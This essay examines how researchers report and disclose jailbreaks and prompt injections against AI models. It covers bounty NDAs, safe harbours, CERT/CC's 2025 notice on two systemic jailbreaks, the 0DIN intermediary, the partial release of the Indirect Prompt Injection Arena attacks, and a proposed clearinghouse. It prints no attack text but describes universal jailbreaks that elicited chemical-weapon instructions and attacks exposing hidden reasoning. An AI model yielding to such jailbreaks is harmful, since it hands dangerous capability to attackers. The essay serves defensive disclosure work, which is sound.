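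Anthropic has given researchers outside the bounty programmes some ways to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that these researchers have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is therefore slightly too strong in Anthropic's case. In January 2026, the company's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had an open form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats. Its security bounty excludes jailbreaks, but its May 2026 policy gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, though it is unclear whether this covers jailbreaks sent to that address.

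Their criticism of other developers is harder to dismiss. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

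Google says it prefers to receive jailbreak reports through the tools inside its products because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. This reasoning has some merit, since bug bounties work best when each report leads to one repair, and a company that paid for every new wording could keep paying for the same weakness indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google already does something similar for prompt injections in Workspace.

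Even if Google is right about rewards, it could accept reports without paying for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried its existing tools. They got no acknowledgement after clicking the thumbs-down button under an answer, and the form for legal complaints came with a warning that Google might not act. Both tools let a user complain about a particular answer but not explain the method behind it. The method is the most important part of a report about a template, because the next attacker will use it to get a different answer.

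### Secrecy terms and legal risk

Anyone who joins one of the two biology programmes must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* may say that the programme exists and that they are in it, but very little else. They must keep the test questions, the details of the classifiers and the names of other participants secret. OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5.5 programme covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

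The biggest problem with these terms is that they may prevent a finder from warning other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements leave this legally unclear. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five developers' models could therefore earn a reward from one of them while the other four hear nothing about it. Anthropic keeps the right to share whatever participants submit, so it could warn other developers itself, but the programme's terms don't oblige it to.

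Anthropic's security bounty policy allows researchers to report similar flaws to other organisations. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a finding to Anthropic's open programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks without an NDA, report the same jailbreak to other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing with the company.

The company also loosened its secrecy terms for software flaws that its partners find with Claude Mythos. A spokesperson told Techzine that the partners had originally asked for confidentiality because they didn't want to become targets. In May 2026, the company allowed them to share findings with other companies, regulators, journalists and the public, provided they follow responsible disclosure standards. People who find jailbreaks in the biology programme have no comparable permission to share them.

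Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anybody would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not be paid. Some capable testers seem to agree. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an online commenter who worked on such problems but thought the NDA was a lot to ask. A few complaints on a forum are weak evidence that skilled people are staying away. The developers could settle the question by publishing how many accepted applicants decline to sign.

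Researchers who work outside the programmes take a legal risk. Testing whether a model will give dangerous answers can violate its developer's usage policy, and reporting a jailbreak reveals that the researcher did so. Many security programmes offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Anthropic's covers good-faith research under its security policy, but Anthropic alone decides who qualifies, and the same policy puts jailbreaks outside the bounty's scope. Even a researcher who read the policy carefully could be unsure whether the safe harbour applies.

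The risk is greater for someone investigating a template, because testing it properly means trying it on several companies' models, and one company's promise doesn't bind the others. X, for instance, has banned jailbreaking in its terms since January 2026.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some developers may ignore reports because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them for negligence. They cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill that would have limited developers' liability as evidence that liability concerns developers. OpenAI retreated after public criticism, and Anthropic opposed the bill. But supporting such a bill doesn't show that a company ignores reports, and ignoring them may not reduce its legal risk, since the researcher still has a copy of the unanswered email.

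### What Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose

They ask developers for four changes that each company could make by itself. NDAs should cover prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers should be free to warn governments and other affected developers at any time, and to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. Developers should publish the standards they use to grade jailbreaks and ideally allow appeals to an independent expert. Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover more kinds of harm. Companies should also regularly exchange jailbreak data and defences.

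Narrower NDAs look like the best of these options. They cost almost nothing, keep the dangerous text secret, and remove the rule that does the most damage when an attack works on several models. An appeals process would be slower and more expensive, and few outsiders are qualified to judge whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent clearinghouse. A researcher would report a jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would check and grade it, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and set a limited period of secrecy. The developers would fund the researcher's reward. When the secrecy period ended, the researcher could publish with credit, and the clearinghouse would release figures on how many jailbreaks people report and how long each developer takes to fix them.

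Those figures would be valuable because developers publish so little about fix times. They would also embarrass the slowest company. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, sells or provides the kind of testing that would benefit from such a system, but most of the case against the current arrangements rests on the developers' terms, which anyone can read.

But a clearinghouse would be a very attractive target for theft because it would hold working attacks on every major model before anyone had fixed them. The thief could be an insider, like the executive who sold eight exploits from a US defence contractor. The clearinghouse could reduce the danger by deleting prompts after a fix, or by passing encrypted reports directly to developers and keeping only a summary. Either measure would make it less able to check the developers' claims.

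### Warning every developer at once

The nearest existing model is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated reports of software flaws between finders and vendors since 1988. It has already handled jailbreaks this way. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT/CC, 2025) describes two techniques, from different finders, that worked with almost the same wording on many companies' products, and lists eight affected products for one technique and seven for the other.

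CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published on April 25, which gave the first five companies 50 days to respond, Meta 38 and X only 17. CERT/CC did not explain the gaps in its notice, but a coordinator can't give every company equal time if it is still looking for the right contact at one when another is halfway through its deadline.

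Of the seven vendors listed in the notice, only DeepSeek has a statement on record. It called the report a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. According to the notice, various affected vendors had supplied statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, which is hard to reconcile with the six entries that contain no statement. The notice doesn't show which companies made which changes, or when they made them.

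CERT/CC rated each jailbreak as low severity, but thought the risk was higher because they affected so many systems. Its notice briefly described each technique in general terms. A description like this leaves an attacker with plenty of work to do against ordinary software, but a few sentences may be enough for a capable model to reconstruct a working jailbreak. A coordinator that follows the usual format may therefore publish more than it intends.

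Shayne Longpre and colleagues had proposed a system for reporting AI flaws a month earlier, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (March 2025). They recommended standard report forms and rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes with broad scope and legal safe harbours, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone the flaw affects. The shared infrastructure is the most important for attack templates, because someone who finds one can't be expected to know every company whose model has the same weakness.

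In July 2026, researchers from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it a first step towards a clearinghouse, but acknowledge that it depends on developers choosing to take part. The 2025 notice suggests how much this could limit the tool if most of the companies leave their entries blank.

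Developers can also warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, but outsiders don't know how much they use the agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish that information. An industry group can move faster than a public body because its members already have contacts and contracts, but it doesn't help companies outside the group.

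Private reports to several companies sometimes work without a coordinator. Willison describes researchers who found a way to make models reveal their hidden reasoning. They told the model providers, all of which acknowledged the report, and the attacks then stopped working. The weakness lay partly in how the providers protected the reasoning between requests, which is probably easier to change than how a model responds to persuasive text.

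Researchers can also report attacks to a commercial intermediary such as 0DIN. At one count, 0DIN had 61 public reports and 601 hidden ones, according to its *Public Disclosures* page. It sells customers access to the same reports that vendors use for their fixes, hundreds of days before publication. These sales fund the work of collecting and checking attacks, and customers may be able to use the reports to protect their own products. But 0DIN earns more if reports stay hidden for longer, and each additional customer could leak a working template.

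### Releasing part of an attack

A finder doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. After the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues divided what they had collected by audience:

| Who | What they could get |
|---|---|
| The public | The test environment and 95 attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL but on no closed model |
| Companies that took part | All attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
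| The UK and US government AI institutes | The complete data |
| Other researchers | Tests of their models against the full benchmark, on request |

The paper only outlines the five groups of reusable templates, to prevent misuse. Letting outsiders request a test without receiving the attacks is particularly sensible, because a developer can learn how vulnerable its model is without anyone obtaining a template.

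The 95 public attacks are less than 4% of the 2,679 in the benchmark. Publishing only attacks that failed on every closed model protects the most widely used products but leaves researchers with the least interesting examples. A defence that stops these 95 could still fail against the attacks that matter most. The remaining risk falls on users of Qwen and similar open models, although some will have moved to newer versions.

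A failure to transfer is also weak evidence that an attack is harmless, because the organisers normally ran each attack only once per model. An attack with a 5% chance of working on each of ten closed models would fail on all ten about 60% of the time. Running the 95 selected attacks another 20 times each would have cost little and identified most attacks like this.

A larger gap in the sharing rule is that each company received attacks that worked on its own models and on open ones, but not those that worked on competitors' closed models. For example, the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 also worked well on every other model. Anthropic would get them, but a company with a much more vulnerable closed model would not, unless the same texts had also broken its own model in the contest. Companies may not want competitors to see how their products fail, but Gray Swan could have removed the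 model names and shared the attacks.

The same person can decide differently from one month to the next. In June 2026, Pliny publicised the disputed Fable 5 jailbreak within days of the launch, but in July Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak and withheld the technique.

Withholding the details kept casual users from copying the attack. But a public claim that the attack exists may be enough to start other skilled attackers looking for it. The claim is also very hard for outsiders to evaluate, since they can't test the technique. If "universal" meant that the attack worked on many models, the developers of all those models needed a warning, and they could not have learned what to fix from a public announcement without the details.

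A finder in this position could give the developers the text and get most of the credit that a public post brings, without publishing the attack. Miller's method of posting a hash would prove that the finder had the text on a certain date. An independent tester, such as one of the government institutes, could confirm that the attack works and report on how many tasks and models.
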